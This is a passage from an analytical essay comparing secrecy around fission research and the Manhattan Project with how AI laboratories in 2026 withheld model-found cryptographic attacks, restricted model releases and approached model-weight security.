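| Heisenberg, from theory | December 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, measured and withheld | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, measured | January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Fermi's group in Chicago, measured | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Park and colleagues, from a modern simulation | 2024 | 3.2 |

### Would Fermi's figure have helped Germany?

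The best argument for Weart's suggestion is that publishing the figure Fermi kept secret would have shown the Germans that an experiment supported their estimate. Heisenberg had been using the same figure since the previous December. Publication would also have given Bothe a strong reason to doubt his own result.

However, the German Army learned of Bothe's mistake and still rejected carbon. In its February 1942 review of the uranium project, the Army acknowledged that his graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true absorption figure was probably lower. It rejected carbon because it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable judgement. The manufacturer, Siemens, had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports had stopped in January 1940. Coke of any kind was very scarce because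 the steel industry needed it. By then the Army would also support uranium research only if it promised an application in the foreseeable future.

The supply of pure graphite seems to have mattered more than its price. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until physicists learned that a Pennsylvania company was making it from unusually pure local coke. A larger manufacturer then ran its furnaces hotter and for longer, and washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. A German who had read Fermi's paper in 1940 would not have learned about the Pennsylvania supplier or these manufacturing methods.

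Heavy water also had advantages. Höcker calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon for the same mass of uranium. Germany also controlled the main plant that made it after invading Norway in 1940. The documents that Park and colleagues translated suggest that a faulty measurement was only part of the reason Germany turned away from graphite. Reed and Ord both repeat the older account, in which the measurement was the reason.

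Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific work at any time. Park and colleagues suspect he meant hotter furnaces, which remove most impurities but leave the boron. Also, a paper by Fermi in the summer of 1940 would have reached Germany well over a year before the Army's review, and might have started a search for better coke. Weart's suggestion is therefore possible but rather unlikely.

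Ord raises a different objection, that Soviet physicists published a sound result on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. If so, Fermi kept secret something that was already in print. But Ord gives no reference for the Soviet paper, and Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. The two accounts are compatible, because the Soviets assumed that uranium and moderator had to form a uniform mixture, and such a mixture would not work without enriched uranium, however good the graphite was. Still, the objection shouldn't count for much until someone identifies the paper.

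Withholding the figure may also have hurt Britain, which was already at war with Germany. British physicists made their own discouraging measurement of graphite and followed Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped from France with a supply of heavy water, in working with that instead. The Americans told the British only later that their graphite measurement was wrong.

### Plutonium

Turner's prediction of plutonium stayed unpublished, but the letter on neptunium, the step before plutonium, appeared in June 1940. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940 and the British in early 1941. Ord treats the German idea as independent of the American letter, which may be right, although the letter had appeared only a month earlier.

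Withholding Turner's paper therefore delayed Germany by at most a few weeks. The Germans had the idea but still had to produce the material. They had isolated neptunium by May 1941, but they looked for plutonium without success because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. They even published their neptunium work in 1942.

The American group that did find plutonium sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the details did not appear until after the war, when the journal explained that one letter had been "voluntarily withheld from publication". The letters probably contained more useful information for Germany than Turner's paper did, because Seaborg's experiments had shown that plutonium undergoes fission, which German scientists could only predict.

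The Soviet Union missed the idea until its spies reported it in 1943. The neptunium letter had been in print for three years by then, but it was of little use to Soviet scientists who didn't know why it mattered. After the spies' report, they went back to the letter and got some further details from it.

### What the silence gave away

Secrecy also alerted the Soviets to the American bomb effort. Ord writes that in 1940 they realised the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from the journals. That date looks too early, since American journals were still printing important fission results that June and it would have taken some time for anyone to notice a gap.

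In popular accounts, the person who noticed the missing papers was Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"), he was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin, urging that Soviet research resume.

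The Nuclear Museum's short biography, *Georgy Flerov*, also mentions the letter to Stalin but not the journals. In the letter, Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Flerov had already sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, so he didn't need the journals to believe that one was possible. If the story about the journals is true, he concluded from them that someone else was building one.

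The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Its spies were also reporting on the Western projects, so Flerov's letter may have made little difference. The missing papers were ambiguous evidence of a bomb project, since physicists who left to work on radar also stopped publishing. Correctly guessing that a bomb project existed would also not have shown anyone how to build a bomb.

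A smaller omission gave away a technical detail in 1945. The first release of the Smyth Report, the official American history, contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government removed the sentence from the next version. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

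### The most valuable secret

The most useful thing a government could learn was that a bomb was feasible. In 1940 and 1941 nobody knew whether one would take a few years or several decades, or how many factories it would need. Ord compares the decision to pursue a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. A government could spend a fortune on uranium and still have no weapon, so it had good reason to spend little or nothing. Proof that someone had succeeded would remove much of that risk.

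British and German physicists gave their governments very different advice about whether a bomb could be built. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 that a bomb might need so little uranium-235 that industry could separate enough of it. They reported this to the government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing it in a journal. A British report with a similar conclusion reached Washington in 1941, and Reed considers it the most important single stimulus to the American project that summer. In June 1942, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved only modest construction work, including a bunker for a reactor. Germany had less money to spend than the United States, and it also had much less reason to think that spending it would produce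 a weapon.

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, other countries learned that an atomic bomb was possible and that the Americans had built one. Shapin (2021) writes in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, that "the biggest secret was out". The Smyth Report followed within days, and Soviet scientists read it in translation, although spies had already told them much of what it contained. The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima.

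## Do AI laboratories hold back dangerous findings?

AI laboratories hold back some dangerous findings, but the known cases are few and mostly concern hazards other than AI itself. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld mathematical attacks on encryption, and Anthropic kept a model off general sale for about two months because it was good at hacking. Laboratories also keep many of their methods for building AI secret, though probably more to stay ahead of competitors than to prevent harm, but they freely announce how capable their models have become. The comparable knowledge in the 1940s was that a bomb was feasible, and this was more useful to governments than most of the papers physicists withheld.

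### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one yet, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements designed to resist such a machine.

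Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found that some encryption used on the internet is weaker than people thought. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so the remedy is to switch to different cryptography. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

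Both companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had issued a statement with two other government offices. It confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

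*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been in private talks since the summer about AI and encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

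VandeHei does not name the sources for this account. The companies do not mention a pause in their statement, but they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as resistance to limits on such research by American companies. That makes a long voluntary halt look unlikely, but it isn't evidence that either company ignored the request.

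Outsiders can say little about how serious the weaknesses are because, as Johnson points out, neither the companies nor the government have revealed whether the flaws defeat the affected standards or only weaken the theory behind them. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out.

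### The attack that Anthropic published

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate attack that its models had found. It concerns lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which several post-quantum standards are based. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this attack is important in theory but harmless for now.

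The attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. In the simplest case, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice. This is far slower growth than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. At *n* = 256, the size the standards use, the first formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps and the second gives 2²⁵⁶. But these formulas leave out constant factors, which are enormous for this attack. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks would need much less computation, and they are still hopelessly impractical.

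Anthropic published an attack that nobody can carry out and withheld one that affects cryptography in use. Danger explains this difference better than commercial advantage does, since either result would have brought the company prestige and neither would have helped a competitor much in building models. Gregory Breit's committee made the same distinction in 1940, when it approved harmless uranium papers and held back the rest.

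The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought Anthropic was still slow to publish the harmless result, and wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he did not understand why the company hadn't released the paper once rumours began to spread. He also pointed out that other researchers often improve an algorithm's constants. The review group expects improvements too, so an attack that is safe to publish in 2026 may help someone build a practical one later.

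### How close the case comes to 1940

The 2026 case most resembles 1940 in that scientists found something dangerous and kept it out of print, apparently without a legal order. One rival government was a particular worry in both cases, though in 2026 the reported worry about China came from intelligence officials, not the researchers. Two groups also reached similar results independently, as the French and the Columbia physicists had with neutrons in 1939. Independent discovery weakens the case for long secrecy, because a third group may soon make the same discovery.

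The main difference is that the withheld finding would help someone read encrypted messages or forge digital signatures, but not build a more capable AI. Fermi's measurement of carbon and Turner's prediction of plutonium were steps towards the bomb itself. Their counterpart in AI would be an improved training method, withheld because a hostile government might use it.

Defenders can also replace a weak encryption method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. Secrecy gives other organisations time to do the same, although it cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded to decrypt later. The physicists of 1940 had no similar fix to wait for and could only hope to delay Germany.

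In this respect, the companies' conduct looks more like ordinary computer security than fission secrecy. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. The companies have done much the same on a larger scale. Their silence is good evidence that they think breaking encryption would be harmful, but only weak evidence that they think AI is a superweapon.

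In 1940, a physicist needed a laboratory and some weeks of work to reproduce a withheld result, but anyone with access to a sufficiently capable model might now reproduce a withheld attack by asking for it. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore going further than withholding papers and treating the model itself as a source of danger. They are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

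### The 1939–40 scheme, part by part

**Agreement across rival laboratories.** Szilard wanted every important fission laboratory outside the dictatorships to withhold its results. AI companies have made agreements in 2026, but none is publicly known to cover dangerous findings in general. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

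The cryptography statement is closer to what Szilard had in mind, since two competitors jointly announced that they were withholding the same kind of result. But it binds only those two companies, and only on this subject. In the statement, the companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Joliot made a similar point in 1939, when he was willing to accept a pact only if it covered every laboratory capable of the work.

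Researchers can prove who had a result first without publishing it at the time or relying on a journal's date stamp, as Szilard did. They use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Someone who posts the string today can reveal the text years later and prove that they already had it.

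Charles Hoskinson, whom Aaronson describes as one of many cryptographers briefed on the lattice result, published a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper. Michael DeBono soon discovered the title by using two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it, because a guesser would have needed the number too.

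A better tool than Szilard's postmark now exists for proving when a finding was made. But the joint statement contains no such proof for the withheld findings, and the companies have not disclosed the exact dates. If an academic publishes the same attack next year, nobody outside the companies will be able to tell who found it first.

Circulating findings only to trusted parties is the part of fission secrecy that AI laboratories have copied most fully. Anthropic showed its lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The withheld findings went to the government, and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has said his company was also briefed.

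National borders now restrict sharing more than they did in Szilard's plan, which included laboratories in England, France and Denmark. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it was sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is the closest equivalent to Breit's screening committee. Its 21 members, mostly academics, advise on how to disclose a break in encryption and communicate with those it affects. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that an Anthropic employee announced the group but described it as independent of the company. The group did not explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether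 it had any formal authority.

Breit had no formal authority either, but the physicists he dealt with had few other places to publish. A modern laboratory can post a paper on its own website, as Anthropic did with the lattice results, so the group can review only what a laboratory chooses to show it. The group also tends to favour openness, and has urged laboratories to share more of their findings, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt.

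A committee for cryptography would also miss dangerous results that look like something else, as the neptunium letter did in 1940. OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems in logic are. The review group mentions that this result has already led to slightly faster attacks on some lattices, and that these attacks need no quantum computer. Someone screening papers for attacks on encryption could easily have approved a paper about logic.

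No AI laboratory appears to have copied the fund Szilard proposed to compensate young physicists. Employees have less need of one, because their company pays them whether or not they publish. Outside experts are in a worse position. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know about the withheld findings have sworn to keep quiet. If they speak, they risk losing access to information about perhaps the most important event of their careers.

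### Models held back from release

Laboratories have also withheld whole models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper on the model but at first released only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had built and released a copy of about the same size. Few people now regard GPT-2 as dangerous, but the episode set a precedent for releasing models in stages.

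Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how the company created Project Glasswing to give selected organisations controlled access to the model, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The government then forced the company to withdraw its new models until the end of the month, but Anthropic itself had been ready to sell after two months.

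Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic some sales, so it is better evidence than a warning alone that the company believed the model was dangerous. But Anthropic announced what the model could do on the same day it restricted access, so rivals learned that such a model was possible and customers learned that Anthropic had one. By contrast, Turner's plutonium paper went unpublished for years, and the journal did not announce that it was holding a paper on a new route to the bomb.

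### What laboratories still publish

The joint statement on cryptography itself disclosed to every government that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, and that two companies had each done so separately. Three days earlier, the NSA and its partners had announced that the latest American models could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

Like the French estimate of April 1939, these announcements gave other governments a reason to think the effort worthwhile, without explaining how to build anything. A company that shared Szilard's fears might have told only officials, but organisations would then have had less reason to hurry their move to new encryption.

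Laboratories also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results, often including how well it performs at hacking or in biology. They publish mathematical proofs their models have found and research papers on many subjects, including how to make models safer. Some companies also release model weights publicly, which no scheme like that of 1940 would have allowed.

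By the summer of 1940, most American physicists working on fission had stopped publishing their research openly. AI researchers have made no comparable field-wide change.

### Danger or commercial advantage?

Laboratories do keep much of how they build their models secret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing Google's 2017 transformer paper, which described the design behind most current language models.

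The people the newspaper interviewed mostly attributed these limits to competition. The six-month embargo fits that explanation, because six months is a useful lead in a fast-moving market. A dangerous finding would normally need to stay secret for longer, unless someone was using the time to prepare a defence.

Companies sometimes cite both competition and safety as reasons for withholding information. OpenAI did so when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, training data or training methods. Either motive would lead a company to withhold these details, so outsiders can infer very little from the secrecy about which one matters more.

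Secrecy for safety and secrecy for commercial advantage can differ in whom a laboratory tells. Szilard wanted Columbia to send its unpublished manuscripts to its closest competitor, in Paris, because he cared more about Germany than about who won the race. A company protecting a commercial lead would not do this. Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to coordinate over encryption, which did not require either to give up a product. There is no public sign that they share their best training methods with each other while hiding them from everyone else.

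Safety may still play a part in laboratories' secrecy about training. A company might fear what a rival would do with its methods, especially if it trusted that rival no more than it would a foreign government. But a company with no such fear would be just as secretive, so commercial secrecy cannot be treated as equivalent to the withholding of fission research in 1940.

### The case for publishing, and the case against

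The people who must repair weak encryption need to know about it, and there are far too many of them to brief in private. On 3 December, NIST told organisations to speed up their migration but did not name the algorithms at risk. Soghoian fears that this will lead to hurried, expensive upgrades that take important systems down. The silence also did other harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged during the week of warnings, and that a US official felt the need to tell people not to hoard food.

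Publication also lets outsiders check a result. Cryptographers who had seen the lattice attack could explain on the day it was published why it was not yet a threat. No independent group has published a similar assessment of the withheld findings. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that decades of open research and hostile testing made modern cryptography strong. Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

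Leaving disclosure to a government that also breaks codes creates a further problem, because the NSA may gain from a weakness that stays open in other countries' systems. Breit's committee had no such conflict, since it had no reason to want German physicists to succeed. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, though he has no evidence that it did. He also doubts that the government's process for deciding when to reveal software flaws applies to attacks on the mathematics.

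Publishing an attack would still help everyone who wants to read other people's messages, and most organisations will take longer to migrate than Anthropic and OpenAI. AI also makes partial disclosure riskier than it was in 1940. DeBono's models recovered a secret title from little more than a string of characters and some rumours. A model told which algorithm is weak, and that an attack exists, would have a much narrower search.

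Some of that information has escaped anyway. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the hidden attack may work on 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Soviet physicists had learned from a deleted sentence in the Smyth Report in much the same way. Official confirmation would still help an attacker more than Valsorda's guess, and the companies have good reason to withhold the attack itself until the most important systems have replaced their cryptography. Their reason for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker, because few organisations can replace all their cryptography at once, and without the names they cannot tell which systems to change first.

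## How did compartmentalization work, and do AI laboratories practise it?

Compartmentalization goes further than withholding papers, because it keeps results from colleagues as well as outsiders. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. Compartmentalization hid the project from nearly all of Congress and, as far as anyone knows, from German and Japanese spies. It failed to stop Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. AI laboratories have begun to limit which of their own employees can see their secrets, but the measures they have made public are much less strict than the wartime system.

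### Groves's rules

Civilian scientists compartmentalized the work before the Army did. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee came under a new defence research body that copied the Army's and Navy's security rules. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, those rules required strict compartmentalization, classified papers and security clearances for all employees. In March 1942 Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in a short note approving the project. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence.

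General Groves applied the principle much more widely. He wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The project's regulations allowed a person to have classified information only if the job required it, and only as much of it as the job required. Employees were to work in small teams that did not inspect or discuss each other's work.

The Army applied the same idea to factories and suppliers. It split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could learn much from a single set. Firms were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

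Laboratories needed written permission to share results. In June 1943 Groves agreed rules for exchanges between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors and plutonium:

1. The information had to benefit the work at both laboratories.
2. Only people named in the agreement could exchange it, through formal reports, secret letters or visits.
3. Some subjects were off limits, including production reactors, weapons and the schedules for various developments.
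4. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago in person.

Most workers knew only about their own site, and often did not know what their own building produced. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which separated uranium-235, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Security staff could not explain why secrecy mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the troops.

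Code names hid people, places and materials. Los Alamos was called Site Y, and plutonium 94. Oppenheimer travelled as James Oberhelm and Niels Bohr as Nicholas Baker.

### Clearances, agents and censors

Everyone at Los Alamos needed a clearance, but Groves overruled his own investigators when he wanted someone badly enough. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother were former Communists. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month on the grounds that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later said that finishing the bomb quickly came before everything else, including security.

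Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, saw another reason to admit people whose reliability was in doubt. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overrode the Navy. He argued that physicists who already understood fission might be safer inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation. He thought that if a bomb became imminent, the government might do well to bring in practically every physicist who knew the subject.

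The project had its own counterintelligence corps, with eleven branch offices. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and some served as bodyguards to leading scientists, whom they also watched. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's declassified official history, which recorded more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators looked into Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

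Press censorship relied on cooperation. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, heavy water, or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had been reluctant because he feared the request would do more harm than good. Officials still allowed some local news about the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, in Washington state, because complete silence about such large sites would have attracted more attention.

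The voluntary system sometimes failed. Late in 1943, a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and Tennessee papers quoted an official who said the Oak Ridge works was making a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

Secrecy could not stop outsiders from deducing what they had not been told. In early 1945 seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers searched for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked out for themselves that the plant existed, as any technical person might.

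### The Los Alamos exception

Groves at first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer was not strongly opposed, but many of the people he was trying to recruit were, and Groves gave way. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer then accepted tight controls between the laboratory and the outside world in return for freer discussion inside.

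Under Oppenheimer's policy of June 1943, people at Los Alamos could see a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, though Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke. A technical colloquium soon met every week, and Groves complained that the scientists discussed too much of the overall project there. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

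The outer controls were strict. Two fences separated the technical area from the outside, and guards checked passes at each gate. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency, and scientists needed Oppenheimer's permission and a security check to visit another laboratory. Inside, people were careless with documents. Night patrols collected about thirty unlocked ones a week, and Oppenheimer worried that the Army might use such lapses as a reason to take over security.

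### What it cost

Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Scientists had failed to see that they could make enough uranium-235, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". He may have been right about the cause, but Groves was probably not to blame for that delay, because the government had already decided to try to make uranium-235 in quantity when he took charge in September 1942. The best-documented failure of this kind happened in 1941, under the civilian committees, when Briggs filed away the British report.

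The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at Westinghouse, his old employer. He compared working under compartmentalization to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton wanted more people exempted from the rules. Oppenheimer and Edward Teller worried that Los Alamos heard too little from the other sites. British scientists found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to tell them nothing.

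Groves thought that his rules also made people more efficient, because they had to "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. This is more plausible for a plant operator than for a physicist who does not yet know which facts will matter. Groves allowed an exception at Los Alamos, where the design problems were hardest. Perhaps the fairest verdict came from the physicist James Franck, who conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but thought that it had wasted talent and lost precious time.

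### Congress and Truman

The need-to-know rule applied to elected officials too. In late 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project's budget before a congressional committee, and advised him to ask for money he could spend at his own discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) treats this as the start of secret nuclear budgets. For more than a year the project used money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers.

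By early 1944 the project needed too much money to continue in this way. On 18 February Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall met three leaders of the House of Representatives and explained the project's history, its cost and the likely power of the bomb. In June Stimson and Bush gave four senators a similar briefing. All seven legislators agreed to keep everyone else from asking about the spending. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how the money passed through Congress under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson found no real debate about that line. One senator was invited to the June briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

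A few members of Congress persisted. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, wrote to Stimson in February 1945. According to Wellerstein, Engel had heard that scientists had sold the President on the idea of breaking down the atom, and that a single barrel could wipe out Berlin and leave the city in flames for a year. He found this incredible, and threatened to fight the budget and make the rumours public. Stimson and one of Engel's colleagues talked him out of it by promising a visit to some of the sites, and he toured Oak Ridge that May with four other congressmen.

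Senator Harry Truman, who headed a committee reviewing defence spending, had also asked questions, but he dropped the matter when Stimson told him it was secret. Wellerstein notes that Truman had formed some idea of the project's goal as a senator and had even let it slip to a constituent. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's statement that he learned of the project only when he became president in April 1945 is therefore true only of the details. Nobody had told him about it during his nearly three months as vice-president. Stimson mentioned the subject soon after Truman became president, and on 24 April he asked for a proper meeting in a short note, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945). Hamby recounts in *Truman and the Bomb* that Truman received the full report the next day. It predicted that within four months the United States would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known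 in human history".

Wellerstein argues that the project's leaders feared Congress itself, not only leaks from it. Germany probably could not have stopped the American project by learning about it, but Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate. Bush's letters support this argument, since he worried that an appropriations committee would take the bomb for science fiction, a concern unrelated to spies. But he also reasonably feared leaks, as Truman's indiscretion shows. In practice the same rules guarded against both leaks and interference by Congress, so it is hard to say how much of the secrecy was meant for each.

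### The spies it missed

Investigators did catch some Soviet spies elsewhere. In 1943 they identified employees of the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them. Klehr and Haynes describe a similar case in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The FBI and Army intelligence identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey and kept watch on Arthur Adams, the Soviet officer who ran him.

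At Los Alamos they caught nobody during the war. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, lists four men who spied there:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came with the British mission, handed over detailed documents on the implosion bomb. This design uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a fast chain reaction.
- Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, described the implosion bomb and methods of purifying plutonium.
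- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on details of the shaped explosives and of the initiator at the bomb's centre.
- Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, came to public notice only in 2019, through declassified records.

Compartmentalization could do little to stop Fuchs or Hall, because they needed much of the information they passed on for their own work and did not have to break in or steal a safe. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, describes such men as volunteers doing more or less their normal jobs for two masters. Mail censors could not catch them either, since they handed their material to couriers such as Harry Gold, whom nobody had reason to notice. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from political conviction, so a search for unexplained money would not have exposed them.

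Oppenheimer's open discussions may have made leaks worse by letting scientists see more of the whole design. However, Greenglass, a machinist outside the group that attended the colloquium, still had valuable information to pass on. Ord also lists George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, where the rules were stricter. The project's priorities probably mattered more than the colloquium, since Groves needed scarce people immediately and much of his security staff's effort went into preventing careless talk.

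The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely resembled the American plutonium bomb. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. The historian David Holloway thought they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two or three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can give a reliable figure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. Spies could also help less with producing uranium-235 and plutonium, which took most of the labour. A saving of one to three years seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what Soviet scientists would have done without spying, and it cannot be confirmed from documents.

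### RAND's five levels for AI

Model weights are the obvious thing for a spy to steal from an AI laboratory. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Each level should probably stop a particular class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
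|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

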